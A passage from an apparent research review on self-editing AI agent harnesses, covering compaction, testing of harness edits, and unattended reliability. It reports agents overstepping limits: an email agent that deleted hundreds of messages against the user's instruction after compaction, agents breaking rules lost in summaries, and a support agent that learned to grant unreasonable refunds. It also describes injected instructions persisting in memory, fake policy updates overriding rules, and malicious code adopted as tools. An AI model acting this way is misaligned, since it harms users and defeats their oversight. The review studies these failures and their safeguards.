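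More notes didn't always help either. When the notes were statements learned from feedback on eight preferences, violations fell from about 77% with no notes to 20% with ten, then rose to between 25% and 27% with 20 to 150. Gan and colleagues attribute the rise to longer lists spreading the same feedback over more statements, so that more of them are wrong. The longer lists also repeated entries, which may have contributed.

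Repeated updates also left a large gap. After 24 training tasks, ACE violated 48% of a set of five preferences, compared with 88% without memory and 7% when the agent received the preferences directly. Some of this gap was unavoidable because the feedback left out details of two preferences. But Gan and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an update procedure with a persistent bias settles short of the best harness no matter how much feedback it receives.

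### Testing changes to context policies

These problems are especially serious for rules about compaction or retrieval, because their effects may appear only after the history outgrows the window. Each test is then a long run, and few developers can do many of them. In the example with four candidates and ten rounds, the margin in Wei and colleagues' bound is above 1 when there are 13 or fewer fresh tasks, so the rule would reject even an edit that turned every failure into a success.

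Suppose each long run costs $20, roughly the price of filling a million-token window with caching. Testing the current harness and four candidates on 5,350 fresh tasks in each of ten rounds would take 267,500 runs and cost about $5.4 million. With the less conservative figure of 730 tasks per round, the testing would cost about $730,000.

Small tests can find useful edits but overstate the gain. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) revised a research agent's prompts using 24 training and 24 validation tasks. The average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on the validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics, so the gain was about two and a half times as large on the validation tasks. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorized answers, but these didn't raise the score even on the training tasks. Lumer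 and colleagues therefore attribute the inflated gain to choosing among prompts using few tasks and a noisy judge.

An agent could use the same approach to find context policies with very large effects. If one policy regularly finishes a software project and another regularly runs out of context, PACE could accept the better one after eight projects. Confirming a gain of two or three points would take far more projects.

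Measuring 100 compactions in one run provides less evidence than 100 independent tests, because one bad early summary can affect everything that follows. Repeating the same task reduces the noise from individual runs but, as Wei and colleagues note, doesn't add new tasks.

Testing compaction takes less compute with a small context budget, because compaction starts early enough for short tasks to test it. But a policy that works well with 16,000 tokens may not work as well with a million. Wei and colleagues' rule can allow for this mismatch. If the short test's score for each harness could be off by up to 0.05, the measured gain must exceed the usual margin by another 0.10. A short test therefore can't confirm a small gain unless its scores are very close to those from long runs.

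## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and new models

An edit to the harness can pass a careful test and still be useless elsewhere, because the test tasks resemble the ones that prompted it. The fourth premise requires gains that hold for other kinds of task. The gains should also hold for new models, because developers replace their models every few months. Several experiments in 2026 measured how well gains carry over, and much of the gain often disappeared.

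### Other kinds of task

*RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared five automatic methods of improving a harness, including its own, also called RRSI. Every method started from the same harness, used Claude Opus 4.8 to do the tasks and could try the same number of candidates. Each selected its edits on 120 legal tasks. The researchers then ran the finished harnesses unchanged on 40 other legal tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work.

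| Harness | Legal tasks used for selection | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods gained about two points on the other legal tasks, so they had learned more than the answers to particular questions. On the other benchmarks, only RRSI gained more than a point, and two methods scored below the starting harness. One of those two was AHE, which *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports generalizes strongly across tasks and models. The fourth premise is therefore better supported for new tasks of a familiar kind than for new kinds of work.

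RRSI lets the proposer edit any part of the harness but restricts how it searches. The number of separate edits allowed in one candidate falls over the T rounds of a run:

bₜ = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½(1 + cos(πt/T))

If the limit falls from five edits to one, it is three at the halfway point. Smaller bundles make it easier to tell which edit changed the score. Before any test, a separate model call rejects edits that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark, so these edits never get the inflated scores that would make them attractive in later rounds.

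The remaining restrictions apply to scores and token use. Xia and colleagues first ran the unchanged harness repeatedly to estimate the noise in its scores, δ. A candidate must score no more than δ below the best score so far, which prevents small losses that each look like noise from adding up. If a candidate gains more than δ, its token use may rise by at most a fixed allowance plus an amount proportional to the gain. The system also suggests deleting parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains.

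Without these restrictions, the score on the selection tasks rose from 90.5 to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks fell from 43.6 to 40.3. Token use per task rose from 2.42 million to 3.80 million.

RRSI's largest gain on selection tasks was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The resulting harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Opus 4.8, the gains on five benchmarks not used for selection ranged from 1.8 to 4.7 points.

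In the comparison on professional work, RRSI's harness also used 55% more tokens than the starting harness. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from the extra computation. They didn't test the starting harness with the same number of tokens.

### Spending the same compute on more attempts

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, using three models and a simple starting harness with only a command line. Each method could use five runs per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one, while sequential refinement has the model revise its previous attempt. AHE uses the runs to improve one harness for all the tasks, and "harness scaling" revises a separate harness for each task.

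The table shows average success rates. Without tests, the model has to choose or revise its answer using its own judgement. With tests, the score is the share of tasks where at least one of the five attempts passed.

| Method | Without tests | With tests, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 87.1% |
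| AHE | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness scaling | 71.8% | 85.6% |

AHE did worse than both simple methods in each setting. A single attempt with its best harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, up from 67.6% with the starting harness.

An improved harness can be reused, which might justify the extra runs needed to produce it. Five rounds of improvement on 89 tasks take 445 runs, while parallel sampling takes four extra runs for every new task. If the harness worked equally well on new tasks, it would require fewer extra runs in total after about 111 of them. To check whether gains carried over, Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, chose among them using ten more, and tested the winners on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution.

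This test could have missed a small gain. With two runs of 34 tasks, one extra success raises a model's score by about 1.5 points, and ten tasks are too few to choose reliably between harnesses. Wang and colleagues also switched off the part of AHE that searches for ready-made harnesses online, so that any gain would come from the agent's own experience.

They suggest that Terminal-Bench depends little on the harness, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that current models can solve. The remaining failures may be due to the models' own limits. Prime Agent's nanoGPT runs may be a similar case, since the choice of harness made little difference to the final records.

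### Games with unfamiliar rules

Editing the harness helped much more on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Wang and colleagues took VISTA, a harness researchers designed for visual games, and switched off its memory editing. They compared this baseline with versions that let the agent edit its memory or the full harness as it played. All had a budget of 2,000 actions.

| Model | No harness edits | Memory edits | Full harness edits |
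|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3 | 59.3 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 21.1 | 25.9 | 38.2 |

This is close to the on-off comparison that the Continual Harness test on the same benchmark lacked. Most of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement came from skills and tools. In one game, its score rose from 11.8 to 100 with full harness edits.

The gains were smaller on five longer strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. The agents started in Claude Code or Codex and had 12 hours per game. Regular harness updates raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8, and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. Most edits were to memory.

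These results are good evidence that letting a model edit its own harness helps, since the same model did better with its own edits than in a well-engineered harness with the same budget. But each agent adapted its harness to one game, and the experiment didn't test the edited harness on another. It's also unclear from the scores how much of the gain came from better handling of a long history and how much from better knowledge of the game.

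### A fairer test of authorship

The authorship test should give the original and self-edited harnesses the same compute as well as the same model. Otherwise, an agent could pass by adding an instruction to try everything three times and pick the best answer, which its users could easily have done themselves. The compute used to find the edits should count too, spread over the tasks that later benefit from them.

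More attempts help only if the original harness sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)⁵

If each attempt at a task independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is about 97% for p = 0.5 but only 5% for p = 0.01. If a harness always loses a crucial detail when the history outgrows the context window, p is close to zero and repeating the task is nearly useless. Self-editing may therefore have its greatest advantage over repeated sampling on long tasks. Neither the legal tasks nor Terminal-Bench tests this, because researchers didn't select those tasks for exceeding the window.

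The user also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. Five parallel attempts added 14.4 points over a single attempt when tests were available, but only 4.1 when the model had to choose the answer itself.

### Writing useful edits and following them

Another question is whether the model that does the tasks could have written the edits. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well models write updates and how much models gain from using them. It tested seven models on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified for fixing software, MCP-Atlas for using tools, and SkillsBench for applying written skills. The system scored each task before learning from it, so a lesson could help only with later tasks.

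The researchers compared all seven models as proposers by having each write updates for the same three task models. The best and worst proposers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, produced the largest average gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. In one data-processing task, Opus had not filtered for a certain type of event. Qwen and Opus each wrote a skill that fixed the mistake, and the two skills gave the same steps.

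This suggests that an agent may not need a stronger model to write its lessons. But the proposers edited only skills, prompts and memories, and a stronger proposer may matter more when it can rewrite code. *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that two coding harnesses improved more when Claude Opus 5.5 proposed and selected the edits than when Gemini 3.8 Flash did.

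The gains varied much more across the models that did the tasks. The next table shows each model's largest gain, in percentage points, from any of three proposers.

| Task model | SWE-bench score before | SWE-bench gain | MCP-Atlas gain | SkillsBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
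| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 3.6 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-range models benefit most and weak models least. The MCP-Atlas results fit this conclusion well. On SWE-bench, mid-range models gained most, but the weakest model gained more than any of the three Claude models. On SkillsBench, the weakest model gained as much as Opus. Taking the best of three proposers also exaggerates the gains somewhat.

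Lin and colleagues identify two reasons why weak models benefit little. The first is that they often don't load a skill. On SkillsBench, Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. In one run, Qwen3-32B found the right skill but put the loading request inside a larger action, so the system didn't recognise the request.

The second is that they don't follow the skill after loading it. According to a model acting as judge, Qwen3-32B followed its loaded skills in 14% of runs and Opus in 76%. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus but followed them only 35% of the time. Adherence also fell during a run. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 0.52 just after loading to 0.13 at the end, while Opus's fell from 0.89 to 0.80. This is a particular problem for context management, because an agent may load a rule about summaries at the start and not need it until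 hours later.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, argue that rewriting skills for the model that will use them can solve part of this problem. They put skills written by people directly into the context, so the models could not fail to load them. Weak models broke a requirement stated in the skill in 86% of their failed runs. The researchers based a fixed guide for rewriting skills on the common failures. It recommends, for example, giving every requirement a clear completion condition and ending with an independent check.

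With this guide, the stronger model Kimi-K3 rewrote skills for three weak models and raised their scores by 5.1 to 14.1 points. A one-sentence request to make the skills work for all models did 5.1 to 6.0 points worse than the guide. When the weak models rewrote their own skills without seeing any failed runs, their average score fell from 29.4 to 27.1. Self-editing was more useful with feedback, and after five rounds, seven models scored 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with the guide than without it.

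These gains come from an unusually favourable set of tasks. Yang and colleagues selected 103 of 607 tasks because, on those tasks, the skills helped stronger models much more than weaker ones. Across all 607, the skills helped every model a little, with no clear pattern by model strength. The researchers also wrote the guide from failures on the same 103 tasks, so its effect on new tasks is uncertain.

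### A new model in an old harness

Yu and colleagues tuned harnesses for Claude Opus 5.5 and then ran them with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini did worse with these harnesses than with the unedited one in all four domains they tested. The largest drop was on professional work, from 73.89 to 68.41.

They then continued the optimization for ten rounds, with Gemini both doing the tasks and editing the harness. Gemini's score recovered to 73.42 when it was given only the inherited harness, still just below the unedited harness's score. In a second run from the same harness, Gemini also received a record of the earlier edits and reached 84.75.

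The record, Self-Improvement Memory, groups edits by the problem they were meant to solve. Each entry gives the reason for an edit, its predicted and actual effects, and the model and tasks involved. One inherited coding harness had a check that the agent had to pass before it could finish. Without the record, the proposer made the check stricter, twice had to repair deadlocks, and wrongly concluded that it had added the check. With the record, the proposer kept the check and adapted it to the new tasks.

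The result on professional work comes from one run with the record and one without. Ten pairs of coding runs, with different tasks but the same model, provide better evidence. The average score rose from 18.36 to 19.33 without the record and to 21.70 with it. The record helped in nine of the ten pairs, and its average advantage across all ten was 2.36 points (p = 0.003).

An agent that edits its own harness should therefore keep the history of its edits as well as the final code. The proposer in this system reads the whole record every round, so the record will eventually need compaction or retrieval too.

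Inheriting a harness isn't always better than starting fresh. Yu and colleagues passed a harness and its record through successive Gemini models and compared the results with fresh optimization for each model. The table shows the inheriting models' success rates on held-out Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks.

| Model | Unedited harness | Fresh optimization | Inherited harness, then optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
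| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 88.9% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89.7% | 95.6% | 94.8% |

The first model in the chain, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 17.8% in the unedited harness. Switching to 3.5 Flash added 52.4 points, about eight times the largest gain from editing the harness at any stage.

Some edits help a new model immediately. Xia and colleagues moved a harness from Gemini 3.5 Flash to the much weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, whose Terminal-Bench score rose from 11.2% to 14.6%. That is about three more tasks out of 89, on the same benchmark that guided the edits.

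Tuning a harness for several models may make it more portable. On text classification, Yu and colleagues used feedback from Grok, Opus and Gemini to produce one harness, which averaged 75.24 across the three. Separate harnesses for each model averaged 75.20, and the unedited harness averaged 73.28. Harnesses tuned for a single model averaged between 66.84 and 72.24 when all three models used them.

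### When the harness keeps growing

A self-modifying agent may accumulate tools, skills and subagents over time. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens to earlier abilities when a harness grows in this way, although the additions come from outside the agent. The benchmark has 802 tasks arranged in 17 sequences of three to six stages, and each stage adds tools, skills or specialist agents without removing any.

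Without any learning between stages, performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% as tools were added, 13.8% as skills were added and 46.4% as agents were added. These are relative changes, so an agent that had solved 40 of 100 earlier tasks would solve about 35 after a 12.1% drop and 21 after a 46.4% drop. The 46.4% figure is less certain because the agents solved few of those tasks to begin with.

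On a set of business tasks, GPT-5 solved 30.2% with the full catalogue of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task required. But it used 75.8 million tokens with the full catalogue, compared with 27.2 million without it, so a larger harness can put more pressure on the context window even when it improves the results.

Ke and colleagues also let agents learn between stages, using GEPA to revise their prompts and Meta-Harness to revise their code. The table shows success rates with GPT-5 on the business tasks and on a varied set of tasks that use specialist software.

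| What grows | Tasks | No learning | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Business | 30.2% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| Tools | Specialist software | 12.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Skills | Business | 18.9% | 24.1% | 19.4% |
| Skills | Specialist software | 8.3% | 7.4% | 7.8% |
| Agents | Business | 8.8% | 14.9% | 18.5% |
| Agents | Specialist software | 4.2% | 6.3% | 3.2% |

Both methods helped on all three versions of the business tasks, but only GEPA helped on the specialist tasks, and only when the pool of agents grew. The small losses on the specialist tasks were about one task or less, so they are better interpreted as no gain than as harm.

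As the tool catalogue grew, GEPA and Meta-Harness both improved performance on earlier tasks. But on the specialist tasks that needed newly added tools, GEPA lowered performance by 28.5% and Meta-Harness by 11.1%. An acceptance test that checks only for regressions on earlier tasks would miss these declines.

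## Reliability when self-modifying agents run unattended

The fifth premise is that the gains from self-editing hold in long unattended use. Most experiments on self-editing run in simulated or isolated environments, where a mistake only lowers the agent's score. An agent that works for weeks with access to someone's email can do real harm without lowering its score.

### Instructions lost in compaction

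In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she told it "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted hundreds of emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Her post about this had almost 10 million views by early March, according to *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026).

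The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue says the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes this explanation to her. She wasn't certain it was the whole cause. She had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one.

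In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the case as an experiment. They gave an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, a similar instruction and tools for listing, reading and deleting emails. The harness compacted the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 of the 100 sessions.

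The summary lost the instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the instruction survived (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, and mistakes like this might explain why the reminder didn't always work.

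Summaries tend to keep what an agent needs for its next step, which seldom includes rules about what not to do. In a larger set of tests with several compaction methods, Wang and colleagues found that an average of only 17% of these rules survived compaction. In one kind of session, about 90% survived when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and the share fell as the history grew. Compacting earlier might therefore help, but the agent would also have to compact more often.

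Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured how repeated compaction affects stronger models. In one test, ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Three rules in the prompt forbid copying the original, using the internet, and wrapping or adapting the original instead of writing new code. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary instructions asked for constraints to be kept. Models differed greatly, with Claude Opus 4.6's summaries omitting an average of 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's omitting 2.73.

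Salle and colleagues also examined 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions. Compaction lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building from the files it has already written, but those files are unlikely to record that the user told it not to touch the database.

These losses hardly affected benchmark scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 did no worse after 16 or more compactions. This is good evidence for the fifth premise if all that matters is finishing the task. But a new compaction policy that loses the user's rules could also pass an acceptance test based on the score. The study doesn't show that losing the rules led agents to cheat, because the agents that broke them had started doing so before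 the first compaction.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested more directly whether agents break rules that compaction has removed. In each episode, the agent received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that violated it. All seven models obeyed every rule that was still in the context. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of episodes, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. In a separate test, the rate after four compactions was 78%.

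Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. In one test, raising the summary limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. The kind of rule also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies but by only 6 for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database.

The next table shows how often agents broke company policies, depending on which model wrote the summary and which model then acted on it. Each figure comes from 15 episodes.

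| Summary written by | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record came mainly from its own summaries, since it broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summaries. An agent that edits its own summary instructions could therefore become much safer or much less safe, even if it gets no better or worse at following the rules it can see.

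### Keeping instructions in place

One safeguard is to put a rule where compaction can't remove it. Many harnesses never compact the system message, the standing instructions at the start of each call. When Chen put the rule there, compaction caused no extra violations. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, and by 45 when it was a memory entry. Prime Agent's fixed base prompt should give similar protection, but only to rules written before the session began. It would not have covered Yue's instruction, which she gave in an ordinary message.

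A harness can also copy such rules to a protected list and restore them after every compaction, which Chen calls pinning. Pinning eliminated violations in the main tests and added about 47 tokens to the context. The agents still completed 99% of permitted actions, so pinning didn't make them too cautious. Wang and colleagues built a similar tool that finds users' instructions and stores them separately from the summary, and it preserved more than 90% of them.

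Pinning works only for explicitly stated rules, and it can't force the model to obey them. When Chen added a fake policy update attributed to the agent's operator, agents broke the pinned rule in 17% of episodes. Labelling the rule as one that no message could override reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that real policy updates need a separate, trusted channel, because a model can't reliably tell real updates from fake ones in the text it reads. A verifier like the one in ext could block compaction policies that delete a user's request, but it wouldn't solve this problem.

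After the inbox incident, Yue's agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory to show the plan and get approval before acting. If the harness reloads that memory after each compaction, the note works like a pinned rule. If the harness loads it only once, a later compaction can remove it as easily as the original instruction. A more dependable fix would be to change the delete tool's code so that it won't run without the user's confirmation, which would work even if the rule were no longer in the model's context.

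### Mistaken rules that become permanent

Memory can also make a bad instruction last too long. Suppose a payment service is down for an afternoon, and an agent saves a note to skip the payment tests. If nobody removes the note, the agent may still be skipping them months later. Wei and colleagues warn that temporary workarounds can become standing rules as edits accumulate and users lose track of them.

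*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a simulated customer-service agent. The agent saved its experience over 100 rounds of conversation, and the researchers tested it with ten separate requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable at first, then became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It had apparently learned that refunds earn good ratings, and began to apply this lesson to other customers.

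The researchers then tested seven models on 40 invented cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received a history in which some action had earned good feedback, followed by a request where that action would harm the user or the business. In one medical case, a model whose history showed good feedback for reassuring patients suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. On average, the models gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases with the history and in none without it. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so this figure does not estimate how often such failures happen in practice.

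Memory that an agent saves to improve its ordinary work can also make it less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B save strategies from three rounds of software repairs, then gave it requests to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. Some of the drop might be due to the longer prompt rather than to the strategies themselves.

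Saved tools carry a similar risk. In 25 further tests, an agent could write a tool during a harmless task and then use it in a second task where security mattered. On average across eight models, 65.5% of runs were unsafe. The tool was faulty in 34.5% of runs, and in another 31% the tool was safe but the agent used it carelessly. In another case, an agent wrote a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

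According to Wei and colleagues, *SkillPoison* (2026) found that even successful runs can produce skills that cause harm when the agent applies them more widely. Such a skill would pass any acceptance test that used only tasks similar to the original one. Wei and colleagues suggest testing skills in other settings and with some of the original context missing.

Shao and colleagues told models to treat saved experience as a reference and make their own decisions. This raised the coding agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9% and cut unsafe responses in the invented cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. For tools, they propose an automatic vulnerability scan before the agent saves a tool and a second check by a model before the agent uses it in a new setting, but they did not test this. A scan alone would miss nearly half of the unsafe runs, in which the tool was safe but the agent used it badly.

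Rolling back a bad lesson may not be enough, because the agent may already have written other notes and skills based on it. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that recovery also cover those notes and skills and any cached copies. That requires a record of where each entry came from.

### Hostile text that persists

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. If the agent has no lasting memory, the effect usually ends with the session. But a self-modifying agent may save the instructions as a note or skill and load them again in later tasks. Wei and colleagues say that injected instructions can persist from one task to another, citing *Bad Memory* (2026), a study of this risk.

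Shao and colleagues measured the related risk of an agent adopting malicious outside code as a tool. They inserted malicious code into eight popular software projects to make 371 test samples, and asked six models to turn each one into a reusable tool. The most cautious model refused 7.3% of the samples, and GPT-4o refused just one. Refusals rose sharply when the models were told to assess the project's safety first, but even then the most cautious model refused only 69.0%.

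These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better at finding such code. The agents also had to judge each project by reading it. Running new code in isolation before loading it could catch more problems, but malicious code can stay inactive during a test and cause harm later.

Permissions limit the damage when such checks fail. Wei and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access it needs, for a limited time, and never increasing that access just because the agent has a new tool. For example, if an agent can read a calendar but not send email, no tool it writes or downloads should be able to send email either. This wouldn't have protected Yue's inbox, because the agent already had permission to delete messages. Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that can read private files and send messages can leak those files. Wei and colleagues consider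 checking such combinations an unsolved problem.

### Changes that raise the score

An agent that cannot reach the final evaluator cannot raise its score by changing the test, but it can still keep edits that exploit a flaw in what the evaluator measures. In the refund example, the customer ratings could all be genuine and still reward the wrong behaviour.

Edits can also cause harm that the evaluator was not designed to detect. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, an automatic search, to improve how an agent combined several model calls, based on its scores on programming problems. After 20 rounds, the best version produced three answers and used another call to combine or choose between them. It refused 5.6% of harmful coding requests, compared with 36.3% for the original single-call version. The final step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which could also be the most harmful.

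Nothing in the new design looked dangerous, and the programming test did not reveal the problem. Adding a safety instruction to the final step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%. Including harmful requests in the acceptance test would have caught this problem, but separate safety tests can only cover the kinds of harm that someone has thought of.

### Approval, health checks and rollback

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system that puts several safeguards around an agent while allowing changes to its source code. They tested it with OpenClaw, the same harness as in the inbox incident. MOSS works as follows:

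1. It collects failures by regularly scanning recent conversations, or when a user complains.
2. An outside coding agent diagnoses the failures, plans a fix and edits the code. Separate steps review the plan and the code.
3. Temporary copies of the edited agent retry the failed tasks, without access to the user's live data.
4. If the results are good enough, MOSS notifies the user and waits for approval.
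5. After approval, a program outside the agent's container restarts it with the new code and checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three successful checks in a row confirm the update. Otherwise, the program restores the last version that worked.

In the paper's one test of the full process, an agent based on DeepSeek V3.2 had been giving incomplete answers to business-audit questions, partly because it combined several lookups in a single command, which mixed up the results. The edit added 177 lines of code, including some to block such commands. The average score on four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61, still below the benchmark's pass mark of 0.75.

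The test is weak evidence of reliability. The same four tasks guided the edit and measured its success, and the system approved the update automatically so that the test could run without a person. The test also covered only one update, so it doesn't show what happens after 50.

The final checks confirm that the agent is running and responding, so they can catch a crash or a freeze, but an agent that had stopped asking before deleting emails would pass them all. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* points out that even with MOSS's approval and rollback, a new version may fix some failures but do worse on tasks the old version handled.

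Rollback in MOSS also leaves the agent's memory unchanged. MOSS stores conversations, saved memories and login details separately so that users don't lose them during an update. If a faulty version saves a bad lesson before MOSS restores the old code, the restored version still has that lesson in memory. Undoing the whole change would mean restoring the earlier memory too, which could delete useful information from the same period.

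User approval helps only if the user can judge the edit. MOSS lets users see its plans, code changes and test results, but many users could not predict how 177 lines of code would change the way an agent handles their email. Reviewing one edit a week might be realistic, but someone asked to approve 20 a day would probably stop reading them. An agent that has to wait for approval is also no longer fully unattended.

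A staged release gives a new version to a few users first, so that a fault affects fewer people. It works best for common faults. If an edit causes harm in 1% of tasks and the first stage covers 100 tasks, the chance of seeing no harm is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%. Even when harm does occur, someone has to notice it. Staged release is also hard to use for a personal agent with a single user. Cai and colleagues decided against running old and new versions side by side because each agent is tied to one user's data.

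### Actions that cannot be undone

Restoring an earlier harness changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. Wei and colleagues give more serious examples, such as a patient who misses the window for effective treatment or a person injured by a robot. A safeguard against irreversible actions has to work before the agent acts.

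They recommend authorisation checks and physical or spending limits for consequential actions. For robots, they would keep emergency stops and limits on force and speed outside the code that the agent can edit. A similar limit in an email agent's harness, such as no more than 20 deletions a day without approval, would have protected most of Yue's emails. The agent could still have deleted 20 important ones, and someone would have had to think of the limit in advance.

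Making the action itself reversible is often better. A harness could move emails to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or hold outgoing payments for an hour. The delay gives the user time to notice a mistake, but it helps less when an action is urgent or nobody checks.

### Why harness edits are easier to correct

Changes to a harness have an important safety advantage over changes to a model's weights, because people can read instructions, notes and code, compare two versions line by line, and restore the old one. Wei and colleagues note that when two versions of a model behave differently, finding out why may take additional controlled experiments. In the refund case, Shao and colleagues could use the logs to trace a sudden change in behaviour to a particular event.

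The researchers also tested models that had trained themselves on tasks they generated. Safety fell in all of them, even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. In the two models tracked during training, the decline was gradual and could not be traced to a single harmful example that could be removed. Additional safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

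A reviewer can read an edit and still not foresee its effects, as with the AFlow design, which was short and looked harmless. A harness also becomes harder to review as it accumulates hundreds of notes and tools that affect one another. Being able to read edits helps most when they are small and each has a recorded reason, as in Prime Agent.

None of these experiments followed a self-modifying agent through months of real use, so the evidence for the fifth premise is mostly indirect. The premise is most plausible for work in an isolated environment with a strong independent check, such as writing proofs in Lean. It is much less plausible for an agent with access to a live inbox, unless the harness requires approval for irreversible actions and the agent cannot edit that requirement.

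## Longer windows and further training as alternatives

If a model could read a whole inbox in one call, the harness would not need to compact it, and the user's instruction to wait would stay in the model's context. One objection to escaping the limit through harness changes is therefore that the limit belongs to the model, and developers should remove it there, with longer windows, attention that uses less compute, or training that stores experience in the weights. On this view, a harness that edits itself is a temporary fix that later models won't need.

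### Longer windows and cheaper attention

Language models use attention to relate tokens to one another. In standard attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one to calculate how much information to take from it. An input of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons each time the model applies attention, so a million tokens need about 500 billion, and doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons.

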